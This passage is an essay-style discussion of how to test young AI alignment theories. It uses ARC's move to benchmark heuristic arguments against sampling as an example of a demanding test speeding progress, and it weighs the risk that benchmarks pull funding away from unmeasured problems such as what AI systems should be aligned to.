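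These tests are for deciding how much to rely on a theory, and a theory can be worth developing long before anyone should rely on it. Under the standards for young theories, authors mainly need to provide things they can write down now, such as a list of conditions or the name of a rival method. They can also acknowledge that they have not yet defined a term, as ARC does with "mechanistic".

ARC's experience also suggests that a demanding test can speed up theory. ARC had studied heuristic arguments without a benchmark for when its methods were good enough. After adopting the goal of competing with sampling, it reported its fastest conceptual and theoretical progress since at least 2022, and credited most of that progress to the more concrete goal. This is ARC's own account, in a post that also advertises jobs, but the theorems and experiments that followed support it.

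A stronger form of the objection is that a benchmark draws effort towards whatever it measures. ARC now has good results on random networks, while Winer calls the question of what an AI system should be aligned to the most neglected part of its agenda. Comparing methods with sampling will not answer that question. Funders who use these tests should therefore keep some money for problems that nobody yet knows how to measure, but should not accept claims about deployed systems from work on those problems.
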